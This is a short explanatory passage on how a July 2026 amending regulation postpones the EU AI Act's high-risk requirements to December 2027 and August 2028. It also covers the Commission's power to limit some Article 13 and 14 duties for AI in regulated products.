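The European requirements do not apply yet because an amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also allows the European Commission to limit some duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products where product law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this covers.
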